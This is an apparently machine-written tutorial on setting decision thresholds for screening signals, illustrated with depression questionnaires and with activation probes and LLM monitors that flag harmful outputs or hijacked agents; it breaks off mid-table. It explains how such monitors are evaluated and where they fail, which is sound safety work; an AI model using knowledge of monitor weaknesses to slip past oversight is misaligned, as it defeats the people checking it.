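# Choosing decision thresholds for cheap screening signals, and how stable they are in small samples

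## Scores, thresholds and the errors they trade

A screening signal is a quick, inexpensive measurement that gives each case in a large population a score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. Someone must then pick a threshold, also called a cut-off or cutpoint. The screen flags cases that score above the threshold and passes the rest. Cases that truly have the property being screened for are called positives, and the others are negatives. The two groups' scores overlap for nearly any real signal, so every threshold misses some positives and flags some negatives.

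Screening makes sense when an accurate check exists but is impractical to run on everybody. Depression in general practice is a well-studied example. Establishing major depressive disorder takes a diagnostic interview, and few practices have time to interview every patient. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) is a quicker first step. It has nine questions about symptoms in the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The usual threshold is 10 or more. Zuithoff, Vergouwe and colleagues (2010), in *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder*, compared PHQ-9 scores with a structured interview in 1,338 patients from seven Dutch practices. A high score is not yet a diagnosis. In its 2016 recommendation, summarised in the review *Perinatal depression screening*, the US Preventive Services Task Force said that every positive screen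 should lead to additional assessment.

Companies that run large language models want to know which of a huge number of exchanges involve, say, help with a cyber-attack. A second language model could read everything, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a reviewer as capable as the monitored model might double the cost. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, is far cheaper. Activations are numbers the model already computes as it processes text, so the only extra expense is the probe itself. In the design described in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe screens all traffic to the Claude models and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole arrangement adds roughly 1% to the computing cost. A false alarm from the probe leads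 to a second check rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can let the probe raise more of them.

### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, a probe scores the outputs of a language model, and one output in 1,000 is harmful. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for safe outputs and 2 for harmful ones. Real scores are seldom distributed this simply, but these assumptions make the quantities easy to compute.

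Out of 100,000 outputs, then, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are safe. With the threshold at 1.00, halfway between the two means, the expected counts are these:

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 (true positives) | 15,850 (false positives) | 15,934 |
| Not flagged | 16 (false negatives) | 84,050 (true negatives) | 84,066 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures of a screen are ratios of cells in this table.

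| Measure | What it is | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of positives that the screen flags | 84 / 100 = 84% |
| Specificity | Share of negatives that it lets pass | 84,050 / 99,900 = 84% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of negatives that it flags (1 minus specificity) | 15,850 / 99,900 = 16% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are positive | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 84 / 15,934 = 0.5% |
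| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged cases that are negative | 84,050 / 84,066 = 99.98% |

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each use only one column of the first table. Measuring sensitivity requires only harmful outputs, and measuring the false-alarm rate requires only safe ones, so neither requires knowing how common each kind is. The positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, uses a row that spans both columns, so it also depends on the base rate. Reviewers need this figure because they know that the screen flagged a case but not whether it is harmful. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise calls the two predictive values more practical because they condition on the classification.

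Accuracy is a poor measure of a screen when positives are rare. A screen that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9% of these outputs, while the probe at a threshold of 1.00 is correct on only 84%.

The columns of the table show the true status of each case, which in practice means the verdict of whichever costly check serves as the reference. A sensitivity therefore always describes a score, a population and a reference check together. In a Dutch study, Zuithoff and colleagues found that the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of only 0.49 at the usual threshold of 10. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* gives a pooled sensitivity of 0.85 at that threshold, taken from a meta-analysis of comparisons with semi-structured interviews (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*). Zuithoff and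 colleagues used a different interview that covered the past six months, whereas the questionnaire covers two weeks, so a patient who had been depressed in the spring and had largely recovered by summer would count as a miss. They thought that this difference in time frame could easily account for the low sensitivity.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold in the example from 1.00 to 2.33 cuts false alarms from about 15,850 to about 1,000, but the probe then misses 63 of the 100 harmful outputs instead of 16. The positive predictive value rises from 0.5% to 3.6%.

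The depression questionnaire involves the same trade-off. Of every 1,000 patients like those in the Dutch practices, about 130 have major depression according to the interview. Based on the sensitivities and specificities that Zuithoff and colleagues report, a threshold of 10 finds about 64 of them and flags about 44 people who are not depressed. A threshold of 6 finds about 107 and flags about 157. They concluded that the recommended threshold leaves many cases of depression undetected, and they favoured the questionnaire provided that a diagnostic work-up follows a high score. Whether 43 more detected patients justify 113 more unnecessary work-ups depends on how much weight each is given, which the table does not show.

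No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the two groups' scores overlap. In the Dutch study, the median PHQ-9 score was 9 among depressed patients, and the middle half scored between 6 and 14. Among the other patients, a much larger group, the median was 2 and the middle half scored between 1 and 5, so a quarter scored 5 or above. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both at once requires a better signal.

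### The ROC curve and the area under it

When the threshold is higher than any score, the screen flags nothing, so the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are both zero. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, until the screen flags everything and both reach 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A useless signal gives a diagonal line, because it flags positives and negatives at equal rates, while a good signal gives a curve that bows towards the top left corner.

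For the running example the curve has a simple formula. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal population that lies below x. At a threshold t the false-alarm rate is Φ(−t) and the sensitivity is Φ(2 − t). Four of its points, with the counts they produce in 100,000 outputs:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
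| 3.00 | 0.13% | 16% | 16 | 135 | 10.5% |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 37% | 37 | about 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 84 | about 15,850 | 0.5% |
| 0.00 | 50% | 98% | 98 | 49,950 | 0.2% |

People often summarize the curve with one number, the area under it (AUC, or AUROC in much of the AI literature). The AUC equals the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, with ties counting half, so a signal no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. In the example, the score of a random harmful output minus that of a random safe one is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. The tutorial *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* gives a rough scale on which an AUC from 0.9 to 1.0, such as the probe's, is "excellent".

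The AUC is a fair measure of how well a signal ranks cases and does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold, but that independence is also its weakness. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* also interprets the AUC as the average sensitivity over all possible false-alarm rates. This average includes false-alarm rates of 40% or 70%, at which hardly anyone would operate. An operator who can accept a rate of at most 1% cares about the leftmost hundredth of the curve. In the running example, that part contributes less than 0.004 of the total area of 0.92, so a probe could be very good or very bad there with almost no effect on its AUC. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* argues that a test's usefulness in practice depends on the cut-off and the resulting error rates, and that the AUC is only part of the analysis.

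Two monitors with nearly the same AUC can have very different false-alarm rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt for asking a language model whether an AI agent's latest action pursues a goal the user never set. They ran it with two models on the same recorded agent sessions. The AUC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the Claude figure is coarse because that version's score was only a count of suspicious steps. Under the monitor's own decision rule, both versions caught close to nine in ten hijacked sessions, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of benign sessions and the Claude version flagged 3.8%. An analyst using the Llama version would therefore have more than four times as many false alarms to read.

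### Why most alarms can be false

A signal with an AUC of 0.92 can still have a positive predictive value of 0.5%, because the AUC compares one positive with one negative and ignores how many negatives there are for each positive. In the example, there are 999 safe outputs for every harmful one. A safe output scores higher than a harmful one about 8% of the time, so on average about 80 of the 999 score higher than the harmful output. An operator who wants to catch most of the harmful outputs also has to review the safe ones that rank above them.

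The exact relation is:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

When positives are rare, false alarms outnumber true detections unless the false-alarm rate is low compared with the base rate. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate is ten times the base rate, so even a probe with perfect sensitivity would raise about ten false alarms for each true one.

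The same probe looks very different at other base rates:

| Base rate | Positive predictive value at threshold 1.00 | Positive predictive value at threshold 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 10% | 37% | 81% |
| 1% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.6% |

Sensitivity, the false-alarm rate, the ROC curve and the AUC are identical in all four rows. Developers often test on sets where positives are common because measuring sensitivity takes many positives, but precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in deployment. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.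 At a 0.1% attack rate, they put precision at 0.4%.

Results for probes look much like the invented example. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's actions or words could have serious consequences. On test data unlike the training data, the probes reached a mean AUC above 0.91. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best of the language-model monitors, which need much more compute, caught 55%. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so nearly every alarm at that threshold was correct. If only one case in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. High-stakes conversations are presumably much more common than that, since they include ordinary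 requests for medical advice, but attempts at serious misuse may not be.

A screen can be useful even when its positive predictive value is low. At the threshold of 2.33, a team that reads every flagged output reads a little over 1,000 and finds 37 harmful ones, compared with an expected one in a random sample of the same size. That improvement makes the screen well worth using if each alarm takes a minute to read, but not if each alarm cuts off a customer. Health authorities have disagreed over depression screening for largely these reasons. The US task force recommends it where systems for accurate diagnosis and follow-up are in place. *Screening for depression among the general adult population* discusses a 2014 report by the UK National Screening Committee, which advised against routine screening, partly because questionnaires would falsely identify many people in the general population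 as depressed.

### What the operator has to decide

A signal's ROC curve shows the available trade-offs between false positives and false negatives. Choosing one requires four decisions, none of which follows from the arithmetic above.

The choice of threshold depends first on what happens to a flagged case and who bears the consequences when the flag is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues judged that their probes could not be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but thought they could serve as a first filter at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, provided that an alarm only triggers further analysis.

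The operator also needs a rule for turning the screen's purpose into a threshold. One rule is to weight each kind of error by its seriousness and minimise the weighted total. Another is to choose the point where sensitivity exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. A third is to cap the false-alarm rate at the highest level reviewers can handle and accept the resulting sensitivity. These rules can give very different thresholds on the same curve. In the running example, the gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate is widest at a threshold of 1.00, while a 1% cap on false alarms gives a threshold of 2.33.

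The third decision concerns the data. The operator has a limited number of labelled cases, usually with fewer positives than negatives, rather than the two smooth distributions of the example. The choice of negatives also affects the measured false positive rate and precision. The detector with an AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", the harmless sessions in the benchmark that most resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% with only ordinary negatives and 3.9% with only hard ones.

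Last, the operator has to decide under what conditions to keep the threshold. If harmful outputs become rarer and nothing else changes, the error rates stay the same but the positive predictive value falls. If the scores themselves shift because the users, the tasks or the monitored model have changed, a threshold of 2.33 may no longer give a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the operator needs a way to detect the shift and a plan for resetting the threshold.

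## Setting a threshold from likelihood ratios, costs and the base rate

An operator choosing between thresholds such as 1.00 and 2.33 in the running example has to know how strongly a given score points to harm, how common harmful outputs are (the base rate), and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The likelihood ratio measures the first of these. The other two determine how high that ratio must be before an alarm is worth raising.

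### Four kinds of likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of that result among positives divided by its probability among negatives. A result with a ratio above 1 makes the case more likely to be positive, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged. The result can be an alarm, the absence of an alarm, a score within some range, or one exact score. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) defines the ratio for all four and shows that each ratio is the slope of a different line on the ROC plot.

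| Result | Likelihood ratio | Line on the ROC plot | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Sensitivity / false-alarm rate | From the bottom left corner to the threshold's point | At threshold 2.33: 37 |
| Not flagged | (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate) | From the threshold's point to the top right corner | At threshold 2.33: 0.64 |
| Score in an interval | Share of positives in the interval / share of negatives in it | Between the points for the two ends of the interval | From 1.00 to 2.33: 3.2 |
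| One exact score | Density of positives at that score / density of negatives | Tangent to the curve at that score's point | At 2.33: 14.3 |

In the example, the likelihood ratio at a score x is the height of the harmful outputs' bell curve divided by the height of the safe outputs' curve. This is exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2), which simplifies to exp(2x − 2). The ratio is 1 at a score of 1.00, where the two curves cross, and each additional point multiplies it by about 7.4.

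### Updating the odds

A likelihood ratio combines with the base rate by a single multiplication, provided that one works in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a base rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. Bayes' theorem then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An alarm at the threshold of 2.33 multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 37. The posterior odds are therefore 37 to 999, or a probability of 3.6%, which is the positive predictive value calculated earlier from the counts.

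The same arithmetic works for a range of scores. Of every 1,000 patients in the Dutch depression study, about 43 with depression and 113 without it scored between 6 and 9. That is about 33% of the depressed patients and 13% of the others, so a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 and raises the probability of depression from 13% to about 28%.

People often confuse the likelihood ratio for an exact score with the ratio for an alarm, which is any score at or above the cut-off. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh illustrate the difference with an invented test for diabetes. Fasting blood sugar has a mean of 89.7 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 5.0 in healthy people, and a mean of 99.7 and a standard deviation of 7.2 in people with diabetes. One person in ten has diabetes, and the cut-off is 98. A result of 98 or more has a likelihood ratio of 12.0, which raises the probability of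 diabetes from 10% to 57%. A result of exactly 98 has a ratio of only 2.68, which raises it to about 23%. The ratio of 12.0 is an average over everybody at or above the cut-off, including people with results of 105 or 110, which are stronger evidence of diabetes than a result of 98. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh note that several published papers give the slope of the ROC curve at the cut-off as the likelihood ratio of a positive test, but the slope is the ratio for the exact score.

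A reviewer who knows only that a case was flagged should use the likelihood ratio for all flagged cases. Someone choosing the threshold needs the likelihood ratio for an exact score, because lowering the threshold slightly adds only the cases that score just below it.

### The rule that minimises cost

Suppose every false alarm has one cost and every miss has another, each defined as the extra cost of handling a case wrongly instead of correctly. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, starts from separate costs or benefits for all four cells of the two-by-two table, but they affect the best threshold only through the ratio of these two extra costs.

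Take a case with score x. Flagging it has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is negative times the cost of a false alarm. Passing it has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is positive times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when the posterior odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Replacing the posterior odds by prior odds times likelihood ratio, and moving the prior odds to the other side, gives the rule:

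flag when the likelihood ratio at x exceeds [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The total cost is the sum of the costs of all cases, so taking the lower-cost action at every score also minimises the total. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same expression by calculus, as the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. The two results agree because the slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of the score at that point.

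The threshold should be higher when positives are rare or false alarms are harmful. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) advises doctors to stay on the lower left part of the ROC curve and accept missed cases if a disease is very rare or a false alarm could lead to dangerous surgery. If the disease is common or finding it is of overriding importance, they should move up the curve.

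Suppose that in the running example a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 999 × 1/100 = 9.99. Solving exp(2x − 2) = 9.99 gives x = 1 + ½ ln 9.99 ≈ 2.15. The table compares this threshold with others on 100,000 outputs, using one false alarm as the unit of cost. Totals were calculated before rounding.

| Policy | Harmful outputs caught | Missed | False alarms | Total cost |
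|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Threshold 3.00 | 16 | 84 | 135 | 8,550 |
| Threshold 2.33 | 37 | 63 | 990 | 7,280 |
| Threshold 2.15 | 44 | 56 | 1,570 | 7,170 |
| Threshold 1.00 | 84 | 16 | 15,850 | 17,440 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

We can check that 2.15 is the minimum by moving the threshold slightly in each direction. Lowering it by 0.1 catches about 4 more harmful outputs but adds about 440 false alarms, or about 111 per extra catch, which is more than the 100 that a catch justifies. Raising it by 0.1 avoids only about 91 false alarms for each additional harmful output missed.

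A threshold of 1.00 is worse than having no probe, because it raises about 190 false alarms for each harmful output it catches, and at these costs the operator should accept at most 100. The same probe, with the same AUC of 0.92, is useful at a threshold of 2.15.

The price of a miss is usually a rough guess, so it is fortunate that the total cost changes slowly near its minimum. An operator who wrongly believed that a miss cost 200 false alarms would set the threshold at 1.80 and pay about 8% more than necessary. One who believed that it cost 50 would set it at 2.50 and pay about 5% more. An error by a factor of ten is another matter, as the best thresholds for a wider range of prices show:

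| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio required | Threshold | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 3.30 | 10 | about 50 |
| 100 | 9.99 | 2.15 | 44 | about 1,570 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84 | about 15,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 98 | about 56,000 |

Each tenfold change in either the prior odds or the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm moves the threshold by 1.15 points. For example, if harmful outputs rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and a miss still counted as much as 100 false alarms, the best threshold would fall from 2.15 to about 1.00.

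When an operator has labelled cases instead of two known curves, the direct approach is to compute the average cost at every candidate threshold and take the lowest. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, a study of tests for tuberculosis in cattle in Chad, *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, uses this formula, where the cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by that of a false alarm:

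average cost = cost ratio × base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

In real screening data too, the best cut-off falls as misses are given more weight relative to false alarms. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) reports the cut-offs that minimise the weighted total of errors for a model that estimates each person's probability of screening positive for autism. When a miss and a false alarm have equal weight, the best cut-off is 0.48 and the model finds half of the positives. The cut-off falls to 0.34 when a miss has twice the weight of a false alarm, and to 0.14 when it has five times the weight. At 0.14, the model finds 99.8% of positives. The cut-off reaches 0.02 at a ratio of ten and stays there at twenty, because the model already finds every positive and a lower cut-off could only add false alarms.

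### The treatment threshold

Doctors know the same rule in a different form. Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the answer. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who does not. Treatment and no treatment are equally good when the probability of disease is

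P = 1 / (1 + B/H)

In the running example, catching a harmful output is worth 100 false alarms, so B/H is 100 and the threshold probability is 1/101, or just under 1%. The score rule gives the same answer. At a score of 2.15 the likelihood ratio is 9.99, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives posterior odds of 1 to 100, which is a probability of 1/101.

This 1% applies to an output that scores exactly 2.15. Among all outputs above 2.15, about 2.7% are harmful. An operator who raised the threshold because 2.7% seemed too low would stop flagging some outputs that are worth flagging.

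The base rate does not appear in the formula for P because the posterior probability already includes it. If harmful outputs become more common, the threshold on the probability stays at 1% while the threshold on the score falls. But the probabilities have to be accurate. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing all a cancer model's predicted risks by ten. The patients keep the same order, so the AUC does not change, but a man with a 40% risk now hears his risk is 4% and may decide against a biopsy he needs.

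A threshold probability can also help people state how much worse one error is than another when they find this hard to judge directly. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, and the odds of 1 to 9 imply that the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A team that monitors a language model can similarly ask how many flagged outputs it would be willing to read to find one harmful output.

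The answer should depend on what the team can do once it has found one. In another example from the same guide, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Only patients with a risk above 10% should take it, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A miss matters only to the extent that acting on the alarm would have prevented harm, so it matters little if reviewers read the alarm a week after the damage.

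Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting one harm twice. Doctors give blood thinners to patients who have had a clot to prevent another. If having the disease means having another clot, and the harm of not treating is also another clot, the formula counts the same event both as a probability and as a harm. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues take the diagnosis as certain and compare the patient's risk of a new clot with the harm of treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk, as in the drug example. They add that practising doctors have seldom used the original model, partly because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

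### When one cut-off on the score is enough

The cost rule is a condition on the likelihood ratio. It becomes a single threshold on the score only if the ratio rises steadily with the score, as exp(2x − 2) does. The ROC curve must then get less steep from left to right. Metz notes that the curve has this shape in theory whenever the decision maker knows the two distributions and uses the test results properly.

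The blood-sugar example doesn't meet the condition because its two groups have different spreads. The curve for people with diabetes is wider, so at low enough blood sugar it lies above the curve for healthy people. The likelihood ratio reaches its minimum, about 0.11, near 80 mg/dL and rises as blood sugar falls further. At 60 mg/dL it is about 8, so the rule could require a doctor to flag very low results as well as very high ones. This effect comes from assuming normal curves in regions with almost no healthy people, not from anything about diabetes. An operator who fits normal curves to a probe's scores should check for the same effect before trusting the fitted ratios at the extremes.

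If the reversal is real, the remedy is to set the threshold on the likelihood ratio instead of the raw score. This also works with several signals. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* shows that the predicted risk from two tests together rises with their joint likelihood ratio, so ranking cases by either gives the same ROC curve. One of its examples uses logistic regression to combine a radiologist's confidence scores from MRI and CT scans into a single predicted risk of lung cancer.

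### Setting a false-alarm budget instead of a price

Many operators have no defensible figure for the harm of a miss, such as one successful request for help with a cyber-attack, but they know how many alarms their reviewers can read. They can then set a false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate they accept, and look for the rule with the highest sensitivity within that budget.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, shows that among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, none has higher sensitivity than the rule that flags cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed value. *On the use of receiver operating characteristic curve analysis* explains that the false-alarm rate corresponds to a test's significance level, and that sensitivity corresponds to its power.

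In the running example, a false-alarm budget of 1% gives a threshold of 2.33. Any different rule with the same false-alarm rate would have to stop flagging some outputs above 2.33 and start flagging some below it, with equal numbers of safe outputs in the two groups. Likelihood ratios are greater than 14.3 above the threshold and smaller below it, so the group no longer flagged would contain more harmful outputs than the group that replaces it, and sensitivity would fall.

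The lemma shows how to make the best use of a given budget, but not whether that budget should be 1%, 0.1% or 5%. Every budget also implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms, which an operator can calculate by working the cost rule backwards. The threshold of 2.33 would minimise cost if a miss were as bad as 999/14.3, or about 70, false alarms. A team that thinks a miss is far worse than that should look for more reviewers. The implied ratio also changes with the base rate. If only 1 output in 10,000 were harmful, the same 1% budget would imply a ratio of about 700, even if the team's view of how bad a miss is had not changed.

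Besides being more convenient, a limit on the false-alarm rate describes limited reviewing capacity better than a constant cost per false alarm does. The cost rule assumes that every false alarm costs the same, but if reviewers can read only 1,000 alarms a day, a false alarm beyond that number may displace a true alarm from the queue or go unread. Keeping to the limit with few safe examples to measure the rate on is a separate problem.

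### Net benefit over a range of prices

An operator who can name a plausible range of prices, though no single figure, can use net benefit. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed it as a way to compare prediction models by their practical consequences using only the data on which the models were tested. If p is the threshold probability, then

net benefit = base rate × sensitivity − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × p / (1 − p)

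The first term is the share of all cases that are true positives. The second is the share that are false positives, multiplied by the odds p/(1 − p) to put them in units of true positives. At a threshold probability of 1/101, for instance, 100 false positives cancel one true positive. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a screen with a negative net benefit is worse than flagging nothing.

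Here is the net benefit of three thresholds in the running example, in harmful outputs caught per 100,000:

| Policy | A miss costs 10 false alarms | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 3.00 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| Threshold 2.33 | −62 | 27 | 36 |
| Threshold 1.00 | −1,500 | −74 | 68 |
| Flag everything | −9,890 | −899 | 0 |

The value of 27 means that a threshold of 2.33 is as good as catching 27 harmful outputs with no false alarms. Of the three thresholds, 2.33 is the best for anyone who would accept between about 40 and 316 false alarms to catch one more harmful output. A manager who would accept 50 and another who would accept 300 could therefore choose the same threshold.

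Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit against the threshold probability and call the result a decision curve. At each threshold probability, the analyst flags the cases whose predicted risk is at least that high. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) applied the method to 740 men who had undergone a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. They judged that most men's threshold for having a biopsy would lie between 10% and 40%, since a 50% threshold would mean that an unnecessary biopsy was as bad as a missed cancer. Throughout that range, using the model to choose men for biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying all of them or none.

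Comparing a test with flagging everything matters more in medicine than it does for rare harmful outputs. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues describe a test for high-grade cancer with a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, in men of whom 10% have such a cancer. At a threshold probability of 10%, the test has a net benefit of 0.03, and biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero. But below a threshold probability of about 7%, biopsying everyone is better than relying on the test, because the test misses 60% of the cancers and men with a threshold that low care mostly about missed cancers.

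A cut-off that looks good by a measure of accuracy can do badly on this comparison. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model of death from coronary heart disease to data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it within 30 years. They set the cut-off at a predicted risk of 0.306, which maximised the Youden index (sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate). The net benefit was good for a doctor whose own threshold probability was close to 0.306, but at thresholds further away it soon fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

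The base rate in the formula must be that of the population to be screened. Using the base rate from a test set rich in positives would make almost any probe look worthwhile.

### Whether to dichotomise at all

Every method so far ends by dividing scores into two groups, which discards information. With a threshold of 2.33, outputs that score 2.4 and 3.5 both trigger an alarm, but the first has a 1.6% chance of being harmful and the second a 13% chance. An output that scores 2.3 does not trigger an alarm, although it is almost as suspicious as one that scores 2.4. Fierz (2018), in *Likelihood ratios of quantitative laboratory results in medical diagnosis*, argues that laboratories should estimate a likelihood ratio for each quantitative result instead of relying on a cut-off. Fierz adds that this would help standardise tests whose raw values are not always comparable between providers.

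The obstacle is that an exact ratio requires the slope of the ROC curve, and real data give a set of separate points instead of a smooth curve. Fierz fits a smooth curve through them. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh consider exact ratios very hard to obtain without a large database, but ratios for intervals need only counts. For the running example, a report could take this form:

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the output is harmful |
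|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | 0.05 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1.00 to 2.33 | 3.2 | 1 in 320 |
| 2.33 to 3.00 | 25 | 1 in 41 |
| Above 3.00 | 118 | 1 in 10 |

The ratios in the middle column would still be correct for a user with a different base rate, who could recalculate the right-hand column. Users with different costs could set their own thresholds. A reviewer could start with the outputs above 3.00.

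The usual reply is that somebody still has to decide whether to act. Vickers and colleagues point out that a model that gives a patient a 40% risk is no use in deciding on a biopsy if nobody can say whether 40% is high or low. Similarly, if an alarm system records scores but has no threshold, whoever reads the scores must decide when to raise the alarm, and may decide differently from day to day.

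The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. A developer who does not yet know the users' costs or base rates has no reason to fix a cut-off. Smits makes this point about the early development of medical tests, when the question is only how well the test predicts. The operator who deploys the signal needs a cut-off, but can keep the score alongside the alarm for use in the next decision.

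There may also be more than two options for a case. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two threshold probabilities for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a further test or treat at once. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. An operator who can pass an output, send it to a reviewer or block it likewise needs two thresholds. The higher one should reflect the cost of wrongly blocking a customer's work, which is generally much greater than the cost of a minute of a reviewer's time.

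## The Youden index and other rules for picking a point on the ROC curve

Researchers who publish a threshold often have no agreed measure of how much harm a miss does, so they use a rule that needs only the ROC curve. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes the Youden index as one of the oldest and most widely used of these rules. *Association of Complete Blood Count Parameters and Systemic Inflammatory Indices*, for example, uses it to set blood-test cut-offs for predicting which premature babies will need early treatment for their lungs.

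The index, written J, is the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, or equivalently the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The philosopher C. S. Peirce published the same formula in 1884, but the index is named after Youden, who presented it in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950). He wanted an objective way to rate imperfect tests and to decide whether two of them really differ.

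People still use J this way. In *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators*, Klotsche, Ferger and colleagues (2009) compared body measurements as indicators of type 2 diabetes in German general practices. Among men, the maximum J was 0.30 for waist-to-height ratio, 0.26 for waist circumference and 0.23 for body mass index. Each maximum occurs at a particular cut-off, such as 102 cm for a man's waist, and researchers can easily go from reporting that cut-off to recommending it to doctors.

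### Calculating the Youden threshold

Suppose a team has labelled 15 outputs from the running example. The 5 harmful ones score 0.7, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.1. The 10 safe ones score −1.3, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.7. The team sorts all the scores from highest to lowest, treats each in turn as the threshold, and counts how many harmful and safe outputs score at or above it. The team can skip values between two neighbouring scores, because they would flag the same outputs as the higher score.

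| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Safe flagged | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
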